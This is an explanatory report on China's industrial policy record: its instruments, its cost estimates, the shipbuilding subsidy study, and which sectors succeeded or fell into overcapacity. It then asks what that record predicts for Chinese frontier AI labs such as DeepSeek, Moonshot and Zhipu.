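# What China's Industrial Policy Record Predicts About Its Frontier AI Labs

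## What is Chinese industrial policy, and who are the AI labs it might shape?

Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries a country has and how fast they grow. China probably spends a larger share of its GDP on it than any other major country. Over the past two decades, its central and local governments have used money, land, regulation and political pressure to build up shipbuilding, solar panels, electric cars, batteries and semiconductors. Some of these industries now lead the world, but several have also had long periods of duplicated investment and price cutting.

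China added artificial intelligence to its list of priorities in 2017. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, reports that Chinese developers now train models only months behind those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, with about a tenth of the funds. The older industries provide the longest record of how Chinese state support affects a sector, so it is tempting to use them to predict what will happen to these developers.

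### The tools

*China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sorts the tools of Chinese industrial policy into five channels and 18 instruments.

| Channel | Instruments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Direct subsidies; corporate tax breaks; research support; government procurement; talent programmes | A 15% profit tax for approved high-technology firms, against the usual 25% |
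| Financial | State equity; targeted credit; capital markets | Guidance funds, state-sponsored funds that buy shares in favoured industries |
| Real economy | Below-market inputs; industrial parks and special zones; trade and foreign investment rules | Discounts on land and energy for priority sectors |
| Party and firms | Advantages for state-owned enterprises; Party cells and regulatory steering; programmes to mobilise and reassure private firms | "Little Giant" status for about 14,600 specialised smaller firms by late 2024 |
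| Overseas | Belt and Road Initiative; overseas finance; industrial parks abroad; technical standards | More than 100 industrial zones in 49 countries |

Much of this support comes in forms other than grants, such as tax deductions. Since 2023, every qualifying firm has been able to deduct 200% of its research spending from taxable profit. A firm that spends ¥100 million on research deducts ¥200 million, and the extra ¥100 million saves it ¥25 million in tax at the standard 25% rate.

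The scheme has no separate row for mandates because they work through procurement and regulation. Government agencies must buy computers and software that meet "secure and controllable" standards, which in practice favours Chinese products. State-owned enterprises must let newly developed Chinese equipment compete in their tenders on equal terms with established products, and subsidised insurance covers part of the risk. Central government rules issued in September 2025 also give domestic goods a 20% price advantage when officials compare bids for government contracts.

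The state can also use equity as much to control companies as to finance them. State entities hold "golden shares" of 1 to 2% in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, all of which develop AI models. These stakes are trivial as investments, but they carry special rights such as board seats and vetoes.

One industry often receives several of these instruments at once. This speeds up its growth but makes the total cost hard to calculate, especially because China does not publish the detailed budget breakdowns that most rich countries do.

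### Who decides what

The Communist Party leadership in Beijing sets industrial policy priorities. Under Xi Jinping, it has moved much of this work from ministries to Party commissions, including two created in 2023 for science and technology and for finance. The National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology turn the priorities into plans. Higher Party bodies promote, audit and discipline the officials who run provinces and cities, which gives the centre power over their careers.

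Those officials do most of the remaining work. They choose projects, court companies and arrange the land, tax concessions and investment money each project needs. Local planning and industry departments still answer mainly to the local government and only weakly to their parent ministries in Beijing.

Local leaders' incentives therefore matter. DiPippo and colleagues find that economic growth is still the main factor in officials' promotion, although Xi has added broader performance measures to the evaluation system. An ambitious mayor has good reason to bring in a visible project in whatever sector Beijing has just named, and so does the mayor of the next city. Xi complained about the result at a conference on urban policy in July 2025. He said that people launching projects keep mentioning artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province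 in the country be doing so?"

This duplication feeds overcapacity, a lasting ability to produce more than buyers will take at prices that cover full costs. It also feeds what Chinese officials call involution (*neijuan*), in which firms work harder and cut prices while returns shrink for all of them. But rivalry between localities has been central to China's industrial rise, which makes it awkward for Beijing to curb. Beijing is trying to impose common market rules across provinces, and in March 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would draw up a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer. Yet some newer targets for officials, such as rapid growth in high-technology "new quality productive forces", may encourage even more copycat investment. Research that DiPippo and colleagues cite suggests that centralisation under Xi has improved compliance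 with orders from the top but reduced the local experiments that used to produce good policy.

### Twenty years of plans

The present system took shape in 2006, when the government published a fifteen-year science and technology plan that promoted "indigenous innovation" and launched 16 megaprojects in fields such as semiconductors, nuclear power and broadband. Early results disappointed the leadership. By 2012 a vice premier was writing that "Chinese capacity for indigenous innovation is weak", according to *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress.

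Made in China 2025 followed in 2015. It named ten sectors, among them semiconductors, robotics, high-technology ships and new-energy vehicles, and set precise targets for market share and the use of domestic suppliers. The government picked 30 pilot cities to advance it. USCC argues that the individual sectors had appeared in earlier plans, and that what was new was combining them into one strategy for manufacturing power.

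China issued a plan specifically for AI in 2017, which aimed to make the country a global leader in the field by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities responded with strategies, research parks and generous subsidies, each hoping to become a national AI hub. China's leaders were then thinking of surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and not yet of systems that write text and code. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind in such systems, which would become the most important branch of AI. Officials had spent two years tightening control over technology companies, but they then loosened some of it to help the companies catch up.

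Confidence returned in early 2025 with R1, a model from the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek. That August the State Council issued the AI Plus initiative in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its headline targets are for how widely AI is used, unlike those of Made in China 2025. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) are to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The government also promises support for open-source AI, including course credit for students who contribute to it. As before, the planning agency coordinates, and every region is told to adapt the initiative to local conditions.

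The government published its latest five-year plan, the 15th, in March 2026, covering 2026 to 2030. Its first objective is a "modernized industrial system", ahead of scientific self-reliance, which came first in the previous plan. It calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in technologies such as integrated circuits. Its ten new industries for priority support include chips and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, but not general-purpose AI models.

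### From grants to mandates

Subsidies eventually fell even as the ambitions grew. DiPippo and colleagues added up the subsidies disclosed by 5,377 non-financial companies listed on China's mainland stock exchanges. The total rose from about ¥80 billion in 2013 to about ¥240 billion in 2022, then fell to about ¥182 billion in 2025. As a share of the companies' revenue, subsidies peaked earlier, at 0.46% in 2020, and fell to 0.29% by 2025. Industrial and information technology firms, which had gained the most after 2018, had the largest cuts in 2024.

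Local budgets explain much of this. Cities had relied on revenue from selling land to property developers. That revenue fell with the property market after Beijing restricted developers' borrowing in 2020. Concern about excess manufacturing capacity may also have contributed.

Meanwhile, the state has relied more on investment and mandates. The number of guidance funds grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024, and many of the stricter procurement rules date from 2023 or later. Stock exchanges have also become a policy tool. *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), from the trade outlet DoNews, reports that in June 2026 the Shanghai exchange published listing guidance for developers of large AI models, who can qualify without being profitable. DiPippo and colleagues interpret these changes as a move from direct spending towards mandates, which spread the cost of industrial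 policy across the firms and institutions that have to comply.

Company accounts document the fall in grants, but nobody has a total for the cost of mandates, so the only evidence of their growth is a lengthening list of rules. The fall in grants also overstates the decline in public funding. Central funding for a scheme that helps households trade in old cars, appliances and electronics doubled to ¥300 billion in 2025, more than all the subsidies that the listed companies reported that year. The money goes to buyers at the point of sale, so it probably never appears in the manufacturers' accounts. The sample also provides little direct evidence about AI labs, because none of the leading ones had shares on a mainland exchange in those years.

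### What a lab buys and sells

A frontier AI lab trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Its main material input is the computing power used to develop and run models, known as compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. US-led export controls limit the sale to China of the most advanced of these chips and the machines that make them.

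Labs use compute for two activities, one of which is training. During training, a model processes large amounts of text, images or other data while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A cheaper method, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It helps labs that are behind catch up, but it cannot by itself take them past the leader.

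Inference means running a finished model to answer users. Training is a large cost before the first sale, while inference costs rise with every request. Newer "reasoning" models raise inference costs further because they work through intermediate steps before answering.

Developers measure and price this work in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, or roughly 100,000 per person, according to a National Data Administration figure cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

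Some labs keep their models' weights private and sell access to the models. Others release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, sometimes under licence limits. Zhipu, a Beijing lab that uses the name Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. A developer cannot recall weights after release, and a rival with enough compute can sell access to the same model.

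### The companies

The Chinese government generally reserves heavy and security-sensitive industries for state-owned enterprises and leaves fast-moving ones, including AI, to private firms. The main AI developers fall into two groups.

Four are large technology companies that can pay for AI out of other businesses:

- **Alibaba**, from Hangzhou, grew out of online retail, runs a large cloud computing business and develops the Qwen models.
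- **ByteDance**, from Beijing, owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok and makes the Doubao assistant.
- **Tencent**, from Shenzhen, lives mainly on games and the messaging app WeChat, and calls its models Hunyuan.
- **Baidu**, the Beijing search company, was early among Chinese firms with a rival to ChatGPT, releasing its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023.

The younger labs have no such cushion:

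- **DeepSeek** came out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7.4 billion, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026).
- **Moonshot**, in Beijing, dates from 2023 and makes the Kimi models. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reports a valuation of $50 billion.
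- **Zhipu** began in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and sells largely to companies and public bodies.
- **MiniMax**, a Shanghai firm with shares on the Hong Kong exchange, earns much of its money from consumer apps for chat and video.
- **StepFun**, also in Shanghai, was the 2023 venture of a former Microsoft executive, Jiang Daxin, and supplies models for phones and cars.

The Chinese press counts the last four among the "six little tigers", a label that TMTPost's *AI六小虎IPO大年* criticises for hiding how much the companies differ. The two groups are also not fully separate. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that in October 2026 Tencent was backing a new DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion. Three big names from other parts of the technology industry are also starting to build their own models, according to The Information's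 *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

Like electric cars and solar panels before it, AI is a sector that Beijing has singled out and many private companies have entered. But a city can offer a solar panel maker land, cheap power and a loan, then count the factory's output towards its growth figures. An AI lab that rents its chips needs less of what a city government controls, although the data centre that houses those chips closely resembles the factory. A factory can also keep making saleable panels for years, while a model may lose most of its customers within months of a better one's release. Whether the history of the older sectors predicts AI's future therefore depends on which of their features AI shares.

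## Where has the policy succeeded, where has it failed, and at what cost?

China built less than 10% of the world's ships at the turn of the century and more than half of them in 2023. Its shipbuilding policy was a great success in market share, but in terms of profit it lost most of the money the state put in. Results in other industries are similarly split, so whether Chinese industrial policy has succeeded depends partly on whether success means market share or profit.

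*Wins and Losses*, a research review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the measures scholars use to judge industrial policy: global market share, revenue, output, research spending, patents and productivity. Each can mislead on its own. Market share doesn't show how much it cost to gain, and patent counts can rise while the typical patent gets worse. The review describes work by Philipp Boeing and colleagues, who found that the importance of the average Chinese invention patent fell between 2000 and 2010, then rose over the following decade.

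Self-reliance is also hard to measure. China's C919 airliner is officially domestic, but foreign suppliers provide about 90% of its components, according to Kennedy's *The Power of Innovation* (2026). Governments and companies outside China often judge the policy instead by how far Chinese firms displace their own. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, which has a preface from the US Chamber of Commerce, warns of growing Chinese dominance in trade and deeper foreign dependence on Chinese suppliers, both of which Beijing may well count as gains.

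### The cost to the whole economy

China does not publish a total for its spending on industrial policy, so researchers have to estimate it. *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) does this for 2019 and compares China's spending with that of seven other economies. It counts six kinds of support: direct subsidies, tax breaks for research, government funding of business research, other tax breaks, cheap loans and state investment funds.

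The researchers tried to count only the benefit to the firm. A state fund that buys ¥100 million of shares owns those shares in return, so they counted only an assumed benefit of 10%, or ¥10 million. For loans, they counted the interest that borrowers saved. They included three items for China only: cheap land, the credit that state-owned enterprises get by owing money to their suppliers, and swaps of company debt for shares.

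The total came to at least 1.73% of GDP, or $248 billion, slightly above a standard estimate of China's defence budget that year. Without the three extra items it was 1.48%. South Korea came second with 0.67%, followed by France with 0.55% and Japan with 0.50%. Germany, Taiwan, the United States and Brazil were all between 0.33% and 0.41%.

These figures probably understate the gap. Where the data were poor, the researchers chose low estimates for China and accepted some double counting for other countries. They also left out direct subsidies to unlisted private Chinese companies and any amount governments overpay when buying from favoured firms. Kennedy later changed some assumptions and arrived at 4.9% of GDP, or about $700 billion a year, The Wire China reported.

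*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), by a team at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the cost of cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors at about 4% of GDP a year, closer to the higher earlier estimate. It uses the accounts of listed companies and the national land registry. It covers fewer instruments than *Red Ink*, so the difference between their estimates must come mainly from how each team valued the support and which firms it covered. The estimates differ by a factor of almost three, but even the lowest makes China the biggest spender in the comparison by a wide margin.

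Announced budgets are a poor substitute for such estimates. By 2021, government guidance funds had a combined target size of $1.52 trillion. Yifan Wei, Yuen Yuen Ang and Nan Jia, also cited by CSIS, found that only 26% of the funds had reached their target and only about a third had made any investments.

Much of the 4% is a transfer to companies from taxpayers, savers and local governments. But the policy also reduces output by sending workers and capital to the wrong places. Subsidies tend to make favoured industries produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers make others produce too little. Using a model of how a broad sample of firms would otherwise use labour and capital, Garcia-Macia and colleagues at the IMF estimated that these distortions lower China's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2%.

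That number covers only misallocation and does not subtract any benefit from technology that Chinese firms developed only because of support. But such benefits have not been large enough to lift national productivity figures. Kennedy writes that productivity growth now contributes almost nothing to China's economic growth, despite the country's progress in high technology. He blames an inefficient financial system and weak rural education as well as industrial policy.

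### What the shipbuilding subsidies bought

National totals cannot show which subsidies worked. The best evidence comes from *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025), a study of shipbuilding. China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Provinces offered cheap coastal land and quick licences to new shipyards, and state banks lent to yards and their customers.

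The three economists had quarterly data on orders and deliveries from 1998 to early 2014 for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards, and annual balance sheets for the Chinese yards. They lacked data on the subsidies, which governments tend to hide because trade agreements restrict them.

They therefore inferred the subsidies from the yards' behaviour. In their model, each yard decides every quarter how many ships to build, how much to invest and whether to close, while potential owners decide whether to open new yards. Ship prices, steel prices and yard size explain part of each yard's decisions. If Chinese yards expand far more than those conditions would justify, their costs must have fallen for some other reason. The economists estimated costs before and after the policy began and treated the unexplained fall as the subsidy.

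By this method, support in 2006 to 2008 cut production costs by 14 to 18% of the average ship's price and covered between half and two-thirds of the cost of opening a yard. The economists then used these estimates to simulate the world shipbuilding industry from 2006 to 2050 with and without the subsidies, and took the difference as the effect of the policy.

This method would wrongly count as a subsidy anything else that lowered Chinese yards' costs at the same time. To check for this, Barwick and colleagues estimated costs jointly for China, Japan and South Korea, and got similar results. Some of the support was also not money, such as faster licensing, which costs the state little.

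Government support for China's shipbuilders from 2006 to 2013 totaled an estimated ¥624 billion ($91 billion), in constant 2000 prices and discounted over time, according to one study. That is almost half of the industry's revenue in those years. Of the total, ¥431 billion went to opening new yards, ¥156 billion to production and ¥37 billion to investment. Many summaries still give ¥550 billion, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

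The policy achieved its official aim. It raised China's share of the world shipbuilding market from 29% to 42%, while South Korea's fell from 48% to 39% and Japan's from 23% to 20%. About 70% of China's extra production replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built, and the rest added to world output.

The subsidies also left China with too many shipyards. In the simulations, 143 Chinese yards opened between 2006 and 2013 with the subsidies and only 64 without them. When orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, many of the new yards stood idle. Without the subsidies, Chinese yards would have produced 19% more for each yuan of capital during the 2009 to 2013 slump. By 2020, almost half of the yards active in 2009 had gone.

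The study's best-known figure is a gross return of 18% on the subsidies. Barwick and colleagues calculated it over the period to 2050 because a shipyard can earn money for decades and some of the support continues. Subsidies over that period total ¥770 billion. They raise Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits from ¥950 billion to ¥1,085 billion, a gain of ¥135 billion, or 18% of the subsidies.

An 18% return here means that shipbuilders ended up ¥0.18 better off for each ¥1 the state put in, whereas an investor earning 18% would get back ¥1.18. A cash gift that changed nobody's behaviour would have had a return of 100% by this measure. The other ¥0.82 went into building and running inefficient yards, keeping idle ones open and lowering the price of ships. Lower prices benefited shipowners, but more than 80% of the ships went abroad, so counting the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the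 return only to 24%.

The return varied greatly with the type of subsidy.

| Support in place | Total subsidy to 2050 | Extra profit per ¥1 | Extra revenue per ¥1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | ¥770 billion | ¥0.18 | ¥0.72 |
| Entry only | ¥231 billion | ¥0.32 | ¥0.66 |
| Production only | ¥225 billion | ¥0.50 | ¥1.53 |
| Investment only | ¥42 billion | ¥0.74 | ¥1.53 |

Production and investment subsidies went mostly to the more efficient yards, which had more ships to build and more reason to expand. Entry subsidies attracted small, high-cost yards that would not otherwise have opened. Combining the subsidies did worse than any single type because the production and investment subsidies then helped those yards survive. The last column may explain why production subsidies are popular with local officials. Their promotion often depends on output and revenue, and a subsidy that loses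 half its value can still raise revenue by more than it costs.

Poor timing worsened the policy's results, because the government handed out 90% of the money between 2006 and 2008, when the industry was already close to full capacity. In a separate simulation, the same amount of production and investment support returned ¥0.38 per yuan spent in those boom years and ¥0.70 in the slump that followed.

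Policy did improve. The government stopped approving new shipyards in 2009, and from 2013 it prioritized a "White List" of approved firms. Supporting only the 56 most profitable yards would have returned ¥0.71 per yuan spent, compared with ¥0.37 for supporting all yards. But only 31 of the 56 yards that officials chose were among the most profitable, and the list favoured state-owned enterprises.

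Supporters of industrial policy would say that shipyard profits are too narrow a test. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that shipyards' costs fell as they gained experience or that rivals copied what pioneers discovered, which is the usual case for helping a young industry. Costs tended to rise with past production, probably because bulk carriers and tankers are mature products. They found more support for two other benefits. A larger world fleet cut freight rates for bulk cargo by about 6% and raised China's trade by an estimated $144 billion a year, compared with average subsidies of $11.3 billion a year. The $144 billion measures trade volume rather than income, and the study does not estimate how much better off the extra trade made China. Deliveries of naval ships also increased severalfold, mostly at state yards that also build commercial vessels, but the military data are limited.

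### Did Made in China 2025 make firms better?

Shipbuilding support began almost a decade before Made in China 2025, so officials may have learned to spend more effectively by then. Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li tested the newer programme using the accounts of 1,120 listed companies that reported receiving its incentives between 2015 and 2018. According to CSIS's summary of their results, innovation subsidies raised the share of revenue that firms spent on research, but Branstetter and Li found no sign of increases in patents, labour productivity, total factor productivity or profits.

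A related paper by Branstetter, Li and Mengjia Ren also studied listed firms, over a longer period from 2007 to 2018. Direct government support was associated with higher employment, but firms that reported subsidies tended to be less productive. This suggests that officials were not selecting the most productive firms. It does not prove that subsidies harm firms, because officials may direct money to weak companies to protect jobs.

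These results don't settle whether Made in China 2025 worked. Three years is a short time for research to produce a patent, let alone a profitable product. Electric cars rose from about 5% of Chinese car sales in 2019, the year after the study's data end, to about half in 2024. The sample of listed companies also leaves out Huawei, one of the most important firms in China's technology drive, which has never sold shares to the public. And if a subsidised company's discoveries help its suppliers and competitors, comparing it with those firms can miss much of the gain because they improve too.

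These objections explain how the study could have missed a benefit, but they are not evidence that the benefit exists. The growth of electric cars after 2018 could be a delayed effect of Made in China 2025, but it could also be due to buyer rebates and earlier programmes, and the firm data cannot separate these explanations. The safest conclusion is that the subsidies quickly raised research spending, and that nobody has measured much other benefit.

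### Successes and failures by industry

Industry histories cover longer periods and can include things that company accounts miss, but they are less exact about cause and effect. The table includes medicines because they succeeded in a different way from the manufacturing industries. Chen and Tang's *When China's Industrial Policy Works* compares rail and petrol cars and provides much of the evidence on both.

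| Industry | Result | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | Success | Chinese firms could not build trains faster than 200 km/h before 2004 and had their own 350 km/h train in 2015. China had 61% of the world's high-speed track by 2022. | Chen and Tang |
| Electric cars | Success | Sales grew from about 5% of the Chinese car market in 2019 to about 50% in 2024. | Kennedy |
| Batteries | Success | One Chinese company, CATL, held 38% of the world market in late 2025. | Kennedy |
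| Solar panels | Success | Chinese firms grew large enough to upset the whole world industry. | Kennedy |
| Medicines | Success | Chinese companies made up 5 of the top 50 developers of innovative drugs in 2020 and 20 in 2024. | Kennedy |
| Petrol cars | Failure | After two decades of joint ventures, state-owned carmakers still relied on their foreign partners' technology and brands. | Kennedy |
| Fuel-cell vehicles | Failure | They qualified for the same types of subsidy as battery cars but did not catch on. | CSIS |
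| Commercial aircraft | Failure | The state-owned manufacturer COMAC had delivered 16 C919s by the end of 2024, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month. | Kennedy |

In this section, a policy succeeded if Chinese firms caught up in technology or won customers, whether or not the industry repaid its support. Chen and Tang, for example, judge rail by whether domestic companies reached the technological frontier and exported advanced products, a test that doesn't show whether the rail lines make money. Several of the successful industries also have severe price wars, which hurt the firms that won.

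The amount of money does not explain the pattern. The leadership has wanted a Chinese airliner since the 1970s. In 2023, according to Kennedy, government research funding was ¥1.64 billion for cars, ¥7.2 billion for large transport equipment (including trains and aircraft), and ¥11.8 billion for computer and communications equipment (including chips).

The form of the money may matter more. Kennedy estimates that electric cars received at least $231 billion in support from 2009 to 2023. Almost four-fifths of this was buyer rebates and sales tax exemptions, which the state granted only when somebody bought a car. Support per car fell from $13,860 in 2018 to $4,764 in 2023 as sales grew. In shipbuilding, by contrast, more than two-thirds of the money helped new yards to open. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because the electric car estimate excludes cheap land, cheap loans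 and local governments' investments in carmakers, all of which help new firms to enter.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

Kennedy and CSIS suggest similar explanations for the pattern, which together include six conditions that favour success: no entrenched foreign leaders, modular products, learning through volume, real customers, competition among firms and access to foreign technology. They developed these explanations after they knew the results, and with so few industries it is easy to find a reason for each one. A stricter test is to look for an industry that doesn't fit the explanations.

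Electric cars fit the first condition well. The established carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had developed much of the technology but treated it as a niche, partly because they were so good at petrol engines. In aircraft, Boeing and Airbus left no such gap for a newcomer. High-speed rail is an exception. Siemens, Alstom, Kawasaki and Bombardier were all established when China entered, yet Chinese manufacturers caught up within about a decade.

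China's Ministry of Railways made foreign train makers compete for access to a huge market by taking purchasing away from local railway bureaus and becoming the only buyer. According to Chen and Tang, it admitted foreign suppliers only through joint ventures and refused to pay if the Chinese partner had not mastered the technology. In the negotiations that ended with Siemens's entry in 2005, the price of a train fell from ¥350 million to ¥250 million and the technology fee from €390 million to €80 million. Entrenched leaders are therefore less of an obstacle when China can make them compete in this way. It has had less success in aircraft, where there are only two main suppliers and China cannot yet do without them.

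Batteries and solar panels are modular, which makes it easier to catch up because a firm can improve one part without redesigning the whole. A large airliner has millions of parts that must work together, and its engines rely on know-how gained over decades of testing and flight. The traction, braking and control of a high-speed train must also work together, yet Chinese companies learned to build these trains, first from foreign designs and later by integrating their own. Modularity seems to make catching up faster, but a patient buyer and foreign firms willing to teach can make up for its absence.

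Large production runs give engineers more chances to find and fix mistakes. The world produces tens of millions of cars a year but at most a few thousand airliners, and a serious accident could end an aircraft programme. Shipbuilding and petrol cars both weaken the argument. Chinese shipyards gained a large market share without any measurable learning from volume. State-owned carmakers had plenty of volume but learned too little from it because their foreign partners supplied the designs, so volume appears to help mainly firms that do their own engineering.

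The fourth condition is real customers, so orders can be a poor measure of progress. COMAC claims more than 1,000 orders for the C919, but people in the industry told Kennedy that Chinese airlines would rather fly only Boeing and Airbus aircraft, which are more efficient and more reliable. Fuel-cell vehicles had subsidies but few willing buyers.

A demanding state buyer seems to work about as well as a private one. High-speed rail looks like a counterexample here too because its only customer was the state, but the railway ministry could demand a better product, and it withheld payment. Electric cars also depended heavily on the state at first. Shanjun Li and colleagues, cited by CSIS, estimate that subsidies accounted for more than half of the electric cars sold between 2015 and 2018. The government could demand better cars too, and after 2015 it tied rebates to technical standards for vehicles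 and batteries. An airline that has to take a domestic aircraft has much less influence over its quality.

Competition among firms was particularly important in cars. Geely, Great Wall, BYD and Chery entered the industry from the late 1990s despite rules meant to keep them out, and were quicker than the state-owned companies. Later the government let Tesla build its own factory in Shanghai, partly to put pressure on domestic producers. But rail succeeded with just three main manufacturers of high-speed trains, all state-owned, and shipbuilding suffered from having too many firms. Whether weak firms lose business matters more than how many firms compete. Chinese officials often keep struggling companies from failing, which is one cause of overcapacity.

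Chen and Tang also argue that success requires a powerful lead agency, and that petrol cars failed because ministries and local governments divided the responsibility. Their comparison with rail is persuasive, but solar seems to have succeeded without such an agency. Jonas Nahm, whose research CSIS also reviews, found that solar firms used the differing aims of central and local governments to get more support, and still innovated. A lead agency probably matters most where the state is the main customer, as it was in rail.

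Most of the industries where the policy succeeded had access to foreign technology. Chinese drug companies recruited scientists who had trained and worked in the West, and now develop medicines jointly with Western firms. Electric cars, batteries and solar panels all began with foreign inventions. China has progressed more slowly in advanced chips, where the United States and its allies have restricted access.

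Petrol carmakers had more access to foreign know-how than almost anyone, through decades of joint ventures, and still failed to become independent. COMAC buys its engines and most of its avionics abroad and has hired several hundred foreign specialists, but according to Kennedy's interviews, COMAC gives them little authority and keeps them apart from their Chinese colleagues. Access only helps a company that has both the ability and a reason to learn, and even then other companies may be the ones that benefit. CSIS notes that the petrol car joint ventures may have passed on knowledge that later helped other Chinese carmakers. If so, the failed petrol car policy contributed to the success of electric cars, and judging it by petrol cars alone would understate what the money bought.

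## Why do favoured sectors end in overcapacity and price wars?

In 2024 China produced 93% of the world's polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar cells, and 86% of its finished solar panels, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. Yet much of the Chinese solar industry has lost money for three years in a row (Huang, 2026, *China's solar slump deepens, raising warning signs for energy storage*). China's electric car makers have also kept cutting prices while winning customers around the world.

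These price wars come from the same local rivalry that built the industries. Beijing names a priority, and cities copy one another in subsidising new factories until the industry can make far more than it can sell. Prices then fall, but local governments keep some of the weakest factories open. The industry exports what it can, and eventually a few firms with very low costs take most of the market.

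### How cities end up building the same thing

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025), the largest study of this copying, used AI language models to analyse about 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. It identified about 770,000 industrial policies and recorded which industries each one favoured and which tools it used. About 80% of the policies came from provinces, cities and counties and only about 13% from the central government, according to *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, a summary from SCCEI at Stanford University.

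The economists measured copying by comparing the industries that cities in the same province supported each year. Two cities score 1 if they support exactly the same industries and 0 if they have none in common. The average score rose markedly over the two decades.

Orders from above explain part of the rise. Before 2013 a city's choice of industries had little to do with Beijing's, but since then the two have been clearly correlated. Officials' competition for promotion also contributes. Some of the copying happens when a mayor or Party secretary moves to another city, which then tends to start supporting industries that the old one favoured.

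The resulting investment can end up in unlikely places. In the first half of 2025 Anhui, a largely agricultural province, imported as much chipmaking equipment as Jiangsu, a manufacturing centre on the coast, according to Xie's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025), a commentary for the Financial Times.

Cities that copy others later also seem to benefit less. Fang and colleagues ranked about 330 cities by when each first supported an industry. Support generally attracted new investment, but less in cities that joined late. Companies' revenue and profit rose in the early cities, but rose less or even fell in the late ones. Late cities were also less likely to choose industries that suited their local strengths. They relied more on simple tools such as subsidies, cheap finance and land, and less on research support.

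Overcapacity is only one possible reason for these weaker results. The late cities may also have designed or run their programmes badly, and the study cannot fully separate these explanations. Its evidence on new companies is clearer, with subsidies and cheap land among the tools most strongly associated with their entry. The link between industrial policy and productivity was "mixed and tenuous". When governments turned against an industry, the number of new companies took about two years to fall, so factories planned during a boom can keep opening well into the slump.

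### Ten plants, and demand for six

An example shows why excess capacity affects prices so much. An industry has ten identical plants that can each make 100 units a year, but customers want only 600 units a year, whatever the price. Each unit costs 50 in materials, labour and energy. Each plant also has fixed costs of 4,000 a year, such as loan repayments, which it must pay even if it makes nothing.

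At full production, a plant spends 5,000 on running costs and 4,000 on fixed costs to make 100 units, so it needs a price of 90 to break even. If the ten plants share the orders equally at that price, each sells only 60 units. Each then earns 2,400 above its running costs but loses 1,600 after fixed costs.

A plant that cuts its price to 89 can take orders from the others and sell all 100 units. It then earns 3,900 above its running costs, and its loss shrinks to 100. The other plants have to match the cut or lose their customers. Each plant has the same reason to keep cutting until the price reaches about 50, where an extra sale only covers its own running cost. Every plant then loses its full fixed cost of 4,000.

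If four plants closed, the other six could make exactly the 600 units that customers want. None would have idle capacity to fill, so none would gain by cutting its price, and the price could rise to 90. It might go higher for a while, but that would attract new plants.

| Plants open | Price | Units sold per plant | Profit per plant | Profit for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, all holding the price at 90 | 90 | 60 | −1,600 | −16,000 |
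| Ten, competing | About 50 | 60 | −4,000 | −40,000 |
| Seven, competing | About 50 | About 86 | −4,000 | −28,000 |
| Six | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Closing three plants would not end the price war. With seven open, any six can supply the whole market, so a plant that charges more than the others sells nothing. Suppose three plants have closed and a fourth is about to, but its city covers the loss to save jobs and tax revenue. The bailout costs the city 4,000 a year. The other six plants lose 24,000 between them, when they would have broken even if the seventh had closed. Their own cities now have a reason to offer bailouts too.

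Owners are slow to close plants even without such help. As long as the price is even slightly above 50, an owner who still has loans to repay loses less by running the plant than by stopping it. Each owner would also rather wait for someone else to close a plant first.

Only part of the industry's losses is waste. Customers gain 24,000 of the 40,000 that the ten competing plants lose, because they pay 40 less for each of 600 units. The other 16,000 is the fixed cost of four surplus plants. But when the customers are foreign, as most buyers of Chinese ships were, the country loses the 24,000 as well.

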